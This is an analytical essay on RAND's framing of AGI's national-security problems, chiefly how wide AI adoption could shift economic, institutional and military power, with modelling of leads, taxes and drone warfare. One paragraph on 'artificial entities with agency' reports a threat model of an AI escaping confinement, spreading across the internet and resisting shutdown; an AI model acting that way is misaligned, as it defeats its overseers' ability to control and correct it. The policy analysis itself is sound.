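# Systemic Shifts in Power: RAND's Hard Problem of AGI and National Security

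## RAND's five hard problems and the place of power shifts among them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with human-level or superhuman performance across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a short paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, on what AGI would mean for the United States. Both work at RAND, a non-profit American research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon. The second of their five problems is a systemic shift in power. States that use AGI widely might gain so much that the global balance of power changes without any single decisive weapon.

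Mitre spent more than a decade at the Department of Defense, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy and advised the deputy secretary on data and AI. RAND made him its chief research officer in January 2026 (RAND, 2026). Predd is a senior engineer who has been at RAND since 2006. He works on the geopolitics of AI and on security and economic competition with China, according to *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, the notice for a May 2025 talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

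The paper came out of RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which began in December 2023 and is now a research centre directed by Predd. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd say the initiative's guiding question is how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. They concede that the timing, technical route and consequences are uncertain. But they treat AI that can substitute for people as a credible possibility, because a government that assumed otherwise would be "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

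Much of the centre's work consists of games, of which it has run hundreds so far, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a format in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads players through a crisis and they work out its implications. The crisis is both an emergency for the United States and a sign of movement towards a world transformed by AI. RAND's operating income and philanthropists fund the work. The donors RAND lists for the parent division include Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, both established funders of work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over findings.

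### Fission in 1938 and AI in 2025

Mitre and Predd published their paper within weeks of Trump's second inauguration, when Washington was hearing proposals for a race to AGI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the top recommendation of its 2024 annual report, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. In its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, recommended a set of parallel "moonshot" programmes with the same aim. The paper's opening comparison bears directly on both proposals, whether or not Mitre and Predd had them in mind.

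The comparison is with nuclear fission. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and within months physicists in several countries could outline how to make a bomb. A neutron splits a nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. With enough of the right kind of uranium, this chain reaction causes an explosion in a fraction of a second. The engineering took years and a vast industrial effort, but people knew from the start that the result would be a bomb and why the first country to have one would gain an enormous advantage.

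In early 2025, nobody could draw an equivalent sketch for AI showing the steps from a more capable model to a decisive weapon. Models were improving quickly on many tasks, and many people expected the first country to reach AGI to gain an irreversible advantage. The lack of such a sketch matters for the race proposals because the original Manhattan Project had a specification. A crash programme for AGI would produce a more capable model, and how much it added to American power would depend on how people used it.

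The comparison gives the physicists slightly too much credit. Niels Bohr, who understood fission as well as anyone, doubted in 1939 that any country could separate enough of the fissile isotope. Experts can therefore mistake an open path for a closed one, and Mitre and Predd do not rule out a decisive weapon. In June 2025 Mitre told an audience at the Pentagon's Strategic Multilayer Assessment programme that no such tool yet existed, according to SMA's summary of the talk, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). In a video that RAND released with his Senate testimony, he had already urged officials to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" themselves, by giving operators enough computing power to experiment.

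### The five problems

Mitre's testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), is the clearest short statement of the list. Mitre presented it on 25 March to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

The first problem on the list is wonder weapons, capabilities that emerge suddenly and give their first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", which leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys so much of the enemy's arsenal that it cannot meaningfully respond. Mitre warned that even if such a capability were never used, it could upset the military balance in important regions, create proliferation risks and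 speed up the race.

The next problem is systemic shifts in "the instruments of national power". Mitre did not define that phrase, but American military doctrine counts four instruments that a state uses to get its way: diplomatic, informational, military and economic. A systemic shift is a change in the relative power of states caused by wide use of a technology across those instruments. In Mitre's military example, several countries' armed forces gain access to AGI and adopt it at scale, which changes which side has the advantage in a basic contest such as hiding versus finding.

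The third problem is that AGI could help people without expertise to build weapons of mass destruction. Mitre pictured a "malicious mentor" that explains each step of making something like virulent malware, tailored to the learner's situation. He added that knowing how to build a weapon is far from being able to build one, though AI agents that carry out tasks themselves may narrow the gap. RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) soon went further on the question of knowledge, concluding in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

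The fourth problem is artificial entities with agency, where the danger comes from an AI that acts in world affairs without anyone's direction. Mitre asked the senators to consider a system with advanced programming skill that breaks out of its confined environment and operates across the internet. If it behaves in ways its designers did not intend, it could do harm that no government chose. In the extreme case, its objective gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

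The fifth problem, instability, can arise before anyone has AGI. If leaders believe that a rival is close to it and that the first to get there will have a large advantage, they may build up arms or strike pre-emptively, and they may do so because they have misjudged how close the rival is. Mitre compared this to the miscalculations that people feared during the Cold War. He and Predd later co-edited *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection with essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

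Systemic shifts in power could contribute to instability, since a state that expects to lose ground may prefer to fight early. In a later article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Mitre and three RAND colleagues traced six paths from AI to war. Two involve the balance of power. A state that has gained strength may see an opening for aggression, or a state that fears decline may attack to prevent it. In RAND's published summary, they judged all six paths unlikely to set off a major war directly, because leaders usually try to contain crises, nuclear weapons still deter, and institutions and human oversight further limit the risk.

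### Adoption over invention

The central claim of the second problem is that the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than being first to the breakthrough. Mitre told the Senate that past military innovation supports this, citing only *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later edited the collection on the race with him and Predd. From this he concluded that states "better postured to capitalize on—and manage" the shifts could greatly expand their influence.

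Suppose one country builds AGI today and needs ten years to work it into its armed forces, ministries and industries. A rival gets AGI two years later but needs only five years to do the same, so it finishes in year seven, three years ahead of the inventor. The two-year lead in invention would have determined which country came out ahead only if the inventor could do something decisive with it before the rival caught up. The intuition behind Mitre's claim is that, for most technologies, retraining people, rewriting procedures and buying supporting equipment takes much longer than the head start. The testimony contains no argument about whether AGI would follow this pattern.

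The word "manage" also matters in Mitre's sentence, because a government could adopt AGI quickly and might still come out weaker. It could automate a large part of its administration and then be unable to cope with the people it had put out of work, or it could hand decisions to systems that its officials cannot check. RAND's earlier *AI and Geopolitics* also pairs the two words, opening with the idea that AI may make some countries stronger and others weaker, depending on how well they "harness and manage" it.

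Mitre gave the senators only military examples of this problem, as one would expect before an armed services committee, but his definition is much wider. If AGI can do the work of engineers, analysts and negotiators, it affects a country's growth, diplomacy and influence over public opinion as much as its military. A country might gain in one of these areas while losing in another.

### One hacking capability, two problems

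AI that can hack shows where wonder weapons end and systemic shifts begin, because the same skill can produce either.

In a splendid cyber strike, one state uses a capability that its rivals lack and do not know how to stop. A small team can carry out the strike, perhaps within hours, and the effect is decisive because the victim cannot respond. The advantage comes from a single breakthrough and goes to whoever has it first. It lasts only while the capability stays secret, and ends once the rival has repaired the flaws or built a similar system.

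Mitre opened his testimony with a different scenario, in which a leading AI company announces that its next model can supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers, "at the touch of a button". He said this could seriously disrupt the cyber offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack networks compared with defending them. He did not assign the example to any of the five problems or say whether it would favour attackers or defenders.

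A million such programmers could search foreign networks for flaws, and could equally find and fix the same flaws in their own country's software. If several states have access to comparable models, the outcome depends on who has enough chips to run that many copies and who can get repairs installed on old power stations or weapon systems that nobody has updated in years. It also depends on whether procurement rules stop an agency from letting an AI change its code. Getting all this in place takes years. The state that gains most may not have invented any of the technology, and its gains may be in defense.

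The two readings call for different policies. A government worried about a wonder weapon would want to build it first, protect the model from theft and plan for a rival announcing one. Those steps would not get the repair installed at the power station. A government preparing for a systemic shift would do better to spend on computing capacity and training, and to secure the authority to change how agencies work. These measures help even if another country makes the breakthrough.

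In practice, people do conflate wonder weapons with systemic shifts in power. According to SMA's published account of Mitre's June talk, power shifts when a nation successfully adopts AGI and gains "a decisive strategic advantage as the first adopter". This is compatible with his Senate testimony, because adopting AGI first is different from inventing it first. But a decisive advantage for whoever comes first is characteristic of a wonder weapon, and in the testimony Mitre described the second problem more mildly, as greatly expanded influence for the states that are better prepared.

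An early lead in adoption might compound if a state used its million programmers to build better AI, or to steal from rival programmes and slow them down. Gradual adoption would then leave one state far ahead, much as a wonder weapon would. Mitre's categories do not exclude this. They separate wonder weapons from systemic shifts in power well at the extremes but less well in between, and the number of cases in between depends on how fast AI can improve AI.

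### How Mitre meant the list to be used

Mitre ended his testimony by offering the five problems as "a rubric" for the National Defense Strategy that the Pentagon was about to write. A reader could use them to check how the draft strategy would address each problem. Mitre gave no probabilities or dates for any of the five, and nearly every sentence about them contains "might" or "could". He called the pace of progress towards AGI, and the shape of the world after it, "uncertain and hotly debated".

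The argument for this approach is that governments seldom choose their crises. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, note that the September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and that the Arab uprisings drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave. A strategy built on one forecast of AI could fail in the same way. In the video, Mitre therefore asked for contingency plans, including plans for a loss of control over an AI system and for a technological surprise that puts China ahead.

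The five problems are quite a demanding test for the proposals of 2024. A Manhattan Project for AGI addresses the prospect of a wonder weapon. It would do much less about systemic shifts unless it also paid for adoption outside the laboratory. It could also worsen instability, an example of Mitre's general warning that progress on one problem may set back another.

But the rubric cannot rank the problems. An official with a fixed budget needs some view of how likely each one is to decide how much to spend on guarding against a sudden weapon and how much on helping slow institutions change. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved on from diagnosis to what a good outcome would require. They name two conditions that depend on each other: a way for people to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful agency, and a global security order stable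 enough for them to develop that way of living.

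## How AGI could change economic strength, political institutions and national advantage

Hosting the world's best AI model may not make a country stronger. Its firms and government agencies first need access to the model, and then have to adopt it by changing how they work. Adoption has to raise the country's output, and the government has to turn part of that output into revenue and influence abroad.

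A naval shipyard that wants to use AGI to build destroyers faster has no access to it if secrecy rules forbid sending drawings to an AI company's servers. If the yard gets access but managers still require the same four signatures on every design change, adoption has failed. Even a yard that can redesign a ship in a week may launch no more ships because it is short of welders. If building does become cheaper, the state gains only if the contractor lowers its price or pays tax on the extra profit.

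The United States seems to be stuck partway through this sequence. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, estimate that the country has more than five million AI processors. In one day these could produce several times as much text as all the books ever written, but according to the paper, nobody has yet used output on that scale to change the foundations of a nation's power. Models may not be good enough, or people may not have learned to use them, much as factory owners at first simply substituted electricity for centralised mechanical power. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, favoured the second explanation when speaking about the military, comparing AI to a feast set before someone whose "jaw is wired shut".

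### Aircraft carriers and machine tools

The claim that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it rests on work by two political scientists. One of them, Michael Horowitz, whom Mitre cited to the Senate, set out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz argues that who adopts a military innovation depends on its financial cost, which is lower when the technology also has commercial uses, and on how much an organisation must change to use it. Such change is hardest for old organisations that define their main task narrowly and spend little on experiments.

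Aircraft carriers are one of his cases. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918, but the Royal Navy continued to treat carriers mainly as support for its battleships, and the Royal Air Force controlled their aircraft for most of the next two decades. The American and Japanese navies learned to mass carriers as a striking force, which meant giving aviators a role that battleship officers had considered theirs. By 1942 those two navies were fighting battles in which the opposing ships never came within sight of each other.

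Horowitz's theory supports the view that inventing something is not enough, but it leaves ample room for a lasting first-mover advantage in adoption, more than Mitre's use of it suggests. When an innovation is expensive and also requires a lot of reorganisation, few rivals can copy it, so the first state to master it keeps its advantage for a long time. The United States, for example, has kept its lead in large aircraft carriers since the Second World War. A cheap innovation that requires reorganisation instead favours newcomers, because they have less to dismantle.

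Jeffrey Ding makes the economic version of the argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries gain more from diffusion, the spread of a general-purpose technology across many industries over decades, than from dominating a new industry and collecting the profits, which is a common account of how countries rise. He thinks some countries manage diffusion better because of their supply of ordinary engineering skill.

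Between 1870 and 1914, Germany dominated synthetic dyes and led in much of chemistry. The United States was weaker in science, but its manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who could carry these methods from one industry to the next. The United States became the leading economic power, but it also had a huge domestic market and abundant raw materials, so the case fits Ding's theory without showing that diffusion was the cause.

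### If adoption takes months

Both cases unfolded over decades, but AGI may spread faster. In the earlier example, the inventor needed ten years to adopt AGI, while its rival started two years later but needed only five. If both adoption times were a tenth as long and the rival still started two years later, the inventor would finish after one year and the rival after two and a half, even though the rival would still adopt AGI twice as fast. A faster adopter overtakes the inventor only when the adoption time it saves is longer than the inventor's head start.

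AGI may shorten the time adoption takes. Access to AI is already spreading far faster than machine tools did. Pruet and colleagues note that roughly one person in ten uses large AI models, although ChatGPT did not exist four years before they wrote. AGI could also ease the shortage of engineers that is central to Ding's account, because a model could do part of the adoption work itself, such as rewriting a company's software and training its staff.

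AGI could not remove every delay in its own adoption. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND simulation study, assumes that chip factories take 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and data centres 1.25 to 5.5 years. Legislatures may also take as long as they do now to decide who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake. AGI would probably spread fastest through work that people do entirely on computers, and far more slowly wherever it needs new equipment or new law. The historical cases are therefore a better guide to how it would spread in shipbuilding than in software.

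Horowitz's two costs give no single answer for AGI either. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, which favours rich incumbents, but downloading someone else's is cheap, which favours flexible newcomers. Much depends on the price of inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model, because a country that can download a model may still be unable to afford to run a million copies of it.

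### Falling wages and the tax base

Mitre and Predd describe an economic route and an institutional route to a systemic shift in power. In the economic route, AGI raises productivity while reducing demand for human labour, and the resulting unrest could threaten the state.

Output can rise while wages fall because AI competes with workers directly. If an AI system can do an analyst's job for $20,000 a year, employers have little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. They can also run more copies of the system, so the economy produces more analysis. In Sytsma's model, capital's share of income stays at 30 per cent and labour still receives the rest, but a growing part of labour's share is payment for work done by AI, which goes to whoever owns the AI.

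Job losses from AI would be a problem for the US Treasury because taxes on labour supply about two-thirds of federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Price, Martineau and Wenger, RAND, 2026). The paper cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, software developers and other highly paid workers hit hardest. The loss of revenue depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices.

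By a rough calculation, an unmarried financial analyst earning $200,000 generates about $65,000 a year in federal income and payroll taxes. If the employer replaces the analyst with a $20,000 AI service and keeps the entire saving as profit, corporation tax at 21 per cent brings in about $41,000. If competition forces the employer to pass the saving on to customers, the tax brings in less. The country produces the same analysis more cheaply, but the government has less money to fund its armed forces and support the unemployed analyst.

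Congress could avoid the loss by changing the tax code. But the balance of power also depends on how automation affects rivals' budgets. China's largest tax is a value-added tax, which it collects whether a person or a machine did the work, although its pension and health funds also rely on payroll contributions. The same automation might therefore strain the American budget more than the Chinese one.

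The unrest is harder to assess. Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025) argues that earlier automation mostly hurt workers with little education, whereas AGI could displace educated elites in a country already under political stress. The economist Carvalho (2025) describes an extreme version in which AGI concentrates the global economy, breaks democratic institutions and eventually makes people less productive. He sees the effect of colonialism on indigenous societies as the closest precedent. He presents this as a tail risk, and his argument does not support a much stronger claim.

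*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven et al., 2026) brings together findings from 26 RAND crisis games held between April 2025 and May 2026. Participants from government, business and civil society played either an economic crisis scenario or one about business and civil society, and worked out what capabilities and plans they would need. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very fast. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

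The games are weak evidence that an AI-driven disruption will happen, because the scenarios start from one. Girven has written that the goal of the wider series is preparedness rather than prediction. The games are better evidence about the policy tools, because so many groups agreed about them. If people who know unemployment insurance and retraining programmes keep finding them inadequate, the government has reason to check them before it needs them.

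AI's effects on the labour market in 2026 look much milder than those in the scenarios. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, 2026) found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause there.

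These studies suggest that some employers are hiring fewer beginners. If this decline in hiring spread to experienced staff, whose salaries supply far more tax, it would be an early sign of displacement. The decline so far does not come close to threatening the state.

### Propaganda and slow regulation

Mitre and Predd describe two ways AGI could affect political institutions. It could produce propaganda good enough to manipulate public opinion and distort democratic decisions, and AI systems could become too complex and unpredictable for regulators to keep up with.

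A foreign government could use AGI to write a different message for each voter, watch how people respond and revise the messages within hours. Making a rival's citizens distrust an election result would be enough to weaken their government at home and make it less credible abroad, even if no one was converted to the foreign government's cause. Better propaganda has a limit because voters have limited attention and may come to distrust everything they read online, but that distrust would still make a democracy harder to govern. Authoritarian states can censor more of what reaches their citizens, though leaders who suppress bad news may also deceive themselves.

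People disagree about whether much more capable AI is two years away or ten, but Pruet and colleagues observe that both are very short by the standards of international security institutions. A regulator that needs five years to write a rule could be too late. Slow rulemaking can also delay adoption, because a hospital or bank may wait until it knows what the law will require. Its country then loses output as well as control.

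National advantage may depend on how well a society absorbs AI. In a recent paper that he discussed on a RAND podcast, the political scientist Michael Mazarr argued that national success may depend on AI's social effects rather than the technology race. A July 2026 RAND paper includes the possibility that nations that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later through modest advantages in resilience and risk management. This is plausible if the leader's systems cause accidents that spread through its infrastructure, but only if its head start is small enough for the more careful country to catch up.

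### Ten times the computing power

The best argument against emphasizing adoption is that computing capacity alone might determine which nation gains the advantage. Pruet and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether a nation with ten times an adversary's AI computing power could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. The question matters even though OpenAI, which sells AI that runs on enormous data centres, has an interest in governments treating computing power as a national resource.

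How much national advantage AGI could bring depends partly on how much of scientific research is reasoning. Suppose AI could do the reasoning ten times as fast but could not speed up physical experiments. If reasoning takes half the time needed for a discovery and experiments take the rest, research becomes 1.8 times as fast. If reasoning takes 90 per cent of the time, research becomes 5.3 times as fast. A tenfold advantage could therefore be decisive in cryptography, where nearly all the work is reasoning, but modest in materials science, where researchers have to make and test the materials. Even these figures assume that ten times the computing power makes reasoning ten times as fast.

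Pruet and colleagues distinguish two extreme cases. In the gradual case, capabilities improve smoothly as a country adds resources, and a state with somewhat less computing power gets somewhat less benefit. In the abrupt case, capability jumps at some threshold, and a small lead in reaching it could be decisive. For example, a logistics plan may look attractive for ten moves and turn out to be a trap on the twelfth. A state whose AI can plan twelve moves ahead can set such traps for a rival whose AI can plan only ten, even though the first state may have only slightly more computing power. Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere.

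If the benefits of AGI arrive gradually, a trailing country would lose more by attacking the leader's data centres than by waiting. If it expects a sudden jump that will leave it helpless, attack becomes more attractive. But a country that spends heavily on computing because it expects such a jump soon will lose ground to a rival that invested in something else if the jump never comes.

### What a three-month lead is worth

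One way to measure how long a lead lasts is to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

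Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. In October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public benchmarks because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. Three months is at the low end of these estimates, and the lag may be longer in the skills that matter most for power.

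All these figures also leave out the stronger models that leading laboratories have not released. If a laboratory keeps a model private for three months before releasing it, an open competitor that appears three months after the release is six months behind.

In the gradual case, a three-month lead is worth little. If a country needs five years to adopt AI, starting three months late is a delay of 5 per cent, which it can easily make up by being better at adoption.

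In the abrupt case, the threshold might be AI that can automate AI research. Sytsma uses estimates that this would make software progress three to six times as fast. If it becomes four times as fast, a leader with a three-month head start makes a year's worth of ordinary progress before its rival crosses the same threshold. The rival then speeds up too, but a three-month gap now represents four times as much capability as before. If that is enough for a decisive cyber operation, the leader has a wonder weapon, and adoption elsewhere in the economy hardly matters. But the lead may bring no benefit if the leader finds no use for it in those three months or a spy copies the model.

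Sytsma's model shows how a short lead could compound through the economy instead. It follows the gaps between a leading and a trailing bloc in technology, deployment and hardware. In simplified form, the technology gap *x* changes each year by

φ + λ*x* + β*z*

Here φ is the leader's initial advantage, which lasts for a set period, *z* is the deployment gap, and β is how much a bloc learns from using AI. If λ is negative, the follower catches up by copying. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader to improve AI faster. With the middle value for φ, a three-month head start makes the leader's technology about 13 per cent better than the follower's. Leaving deployment aside, after five years that advantage shrinks to about 4 per cent if λ is −0.25. If λ is 0.5, the top of Sytsma's range, the leader's technology is more than four times as good as the follower's after the same period.

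Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. With a three-month head start, the leading bloc had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 46 per cent of runs where investment responded quickly and 39 per cent where it responded slowly. A 24-month head start raised those shares to 62 and 58 per cent. The blocs converged in about 20 per cent of runs at every head start, so a longer lead made divergence more extreme but not much more common.

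These percentages are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. The simulations drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of them assumed that AI progress feeds on itself. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, about 5 per cent, produced such a gap. In nearly all of those 82, the leader reinvested its extra income in hardware faster than the follower could. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that people can deploy it reliably.

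A small lead can decide the outcome, mainly if AI speeds up AI research and the leader keeps the benefit. Sytsma sets the top of the range for λ by assuming a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Open-weight models lag only briefly, which suggests that rivals currently copy most advances quickly. That could change once a laboratory has automated its research, because it would have less reason to release its best models.

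### Computing capacity that a government can call on

Pruet and colleagues propose two measures to help governments assess their position. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use that capacity for a national purpose until the capacity is online.

A country could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose one country has ten times its rival's inference compute but needs six months to redirect any of it to military or intelligence work, while the rival needs a week. In a month-long crisis, the rival would have more AI available for that work. Both measures would be hard to calculate, since countries use different models and may conceal their data centres. But the second, unlike a count of chips, would account for the fact that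 private companies own most of the capacity and may not agree with the government about its use.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is an example. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional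 retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The United States thus hosted one of the world's leading AI companies but could not get its models on the terms it wanted. The damage is limited because other American companies make comparable models. It would be much greater if a single company were far ahead, which is what advocates of a race to AGI want. Commercial incentives will also shape how AI develops and spreads, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. A company may prefer selling to banks over adapting its models for a ministry, even if it doesn't object to the ministry's plans.

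## How AGI could change the balance between militaries

Mitre's military example of a systemic shift was a change in the contest between hiding and finding. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a later paper by RAND researchers, develops this idea in detail. It divides warfare into "building block" competitions that recur across wars and technologies, and examines four of them: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It concludes that the US military should look for ways to use AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

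The study looks 10 to 20 years ahead and assumes two rivals of similar strength that both have advanced AI. It therefore excludes the wonder weapon, which only one side would have, and cannot show whether being first would be decisive. Burdette and colleagues ask which ways of fighting are effective when both sides have plentiful machine intelligence. A state gains power if it can adopt these more easily than its rival can.

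### 300 good aircraft against 950 cheap ones

For decades the Pentagon has bought small numbers of very capable weapons, such as the F-35 fighter at about $80 million each, expecting their quality to make up for the lack of quantity. Burdette and colleagues think AI weakens the case for this approach, and they use century-old mathematics to explain why.

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, developed it around the time of the First World War. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, summarises his insight: a force twice as large had once been twice as powerful, but machine guns and artillery made it four times as powerful. Suppose two air forces have *A* and *B* aircraft. Each aircraft on the first side destroys enemies at a rate *a*, and each on the second at a rate *b*. The two forces then shrink according to

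d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side that starts with the larger of *aA*² and *bB*² has aircraft left at the end. This is the Lanchester square law, under which fighting strength is individual lethality times numbers squared. Numbers are squared because an extra aircraft adds firepower and also gives the enemy one more target to shoot down.

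ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the study's example, in which 300 superb autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper ones. If each of the 300 is nine times as lethal as each cheaper one, their strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheaper force has a strength of 950², or 902,500, and wins narrowly. It destroys all 300 and has about 304 of its 950 aircraft left.

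ScienceBlog says the better aircraft kills nine enemies for every one it loses, but in Lanchester's law the nine is a ratio of killing rates. It produces nine-to-one losses only while the two sides are equal in number. With 950 aircraft against 300, the smaller force starts by destroying about 2.8 aircraft for each one it loses, and its ratio gets worse from there. If the exchange stayed at nine to one, the 300 would destroy all 950 and lose only about 106.

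The figure of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. A threefold advantage in numbers was enough to cancel it. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers suggest that nine is probably about as large an edge as anyone can get against a sophisticated peer. A comparison of two aircraft is weak evidence for such a limit. The equations also leave out a tactical advantage of the Mustangs' greater numbers, which is that they often waited near German airfields and attacked the jets as they slowed to land.

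A larger force of cheaper, less lethal aircraft can win at lower total cost when the price ratio is greater than the square root of the lethality ratio. Against aircraft nine times as lethal, drones must therefore cost less than a third as much each. At half the price, the drone force would have to outspend its opponent to win. ScienceBlog reports that a robotic fighter roughly like the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone, would cost an estimated 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20. At that ratio, 950 drones cost as much as 202 J-20s, about a third less than the 300 they would defeat.

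This calculation combines figures from different aircraft, and nobody has shown that a J-20 is nine times as lethal as a Valkyrie. If it were more than 22 times as lethal (4.7 squared), buying quality would again be better than buying quantity. The ratio might be even higher than 22 if the drone's sensors cannot detect a stealth fighter.

The price ratio is uncertain too. *Updating Augustine's Law*, a study of fighter costs by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that unit prices exclude development and upkeep. Government auditors put lifetime upkeep alone at $1.58 trillion for the F-35 programme. Leaving out upkeep probably favours crewed aircraft in the comparison, since a drone can be stored for years and has no pilot who needs flying hours. But CSIS also warns that, at a lethality ratio of nine, a 57 per cent price rise would erase the drone's cost advantage, and a better radar and a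 stealthier airframe could easily add that much. Burdette and colleagues therefore advise the Pentagon not to load every robot with expensive features, and to accept that it will lose some.

Lanchester's law also assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy from the start, that survivors switch to new targets at once, and that nobody retreats or runs out of missiles. The first assumption matters most for a large force. If the 950 arrive in two groups of 475, the 300 destroy the first group, then the second, and still have about 200 aircraft. A side that relies on numbers therefore has to get its aircraft to the fight together, and in a western Pacific war it would have to do that over an ocean.

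*Drones and the Changing Character of War* pairs Lanchester's laws with Hughes's salvo equations, which treat combat as bursts of missiles against a limited number of interceptors. If a fleet can stop 900 missiles, the first 900 only use up its defences, and most of those that follow get through. The effect of numbers therefore changes abruptly around the point where the interceptors run out.

Concentrating a force also makes it easier to see. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) argues that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass forces, and that drone swarms can make attacking viable again only if there is a clear plan for using them. Whether a massed force survives long enough to fight depends on how well it can hide and how well the enemy can find it.

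### Decoys and the limits of computing

Many people expect AI to help militaries find enemy forces more than it helps them hide their own. Big Think's *Hyperwar* (2023), a piece connected with Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, argues that forces will find it increasingly difficult to hide because AI can take in so much information. American operations in 2026 offer some support. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven software, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. This is good evidence that AI helps militaries produce target lists faster. It is weaker evidence that the software identified the targets correctly, and Iran was not a peer that could use advanced AI to direct its decoys.

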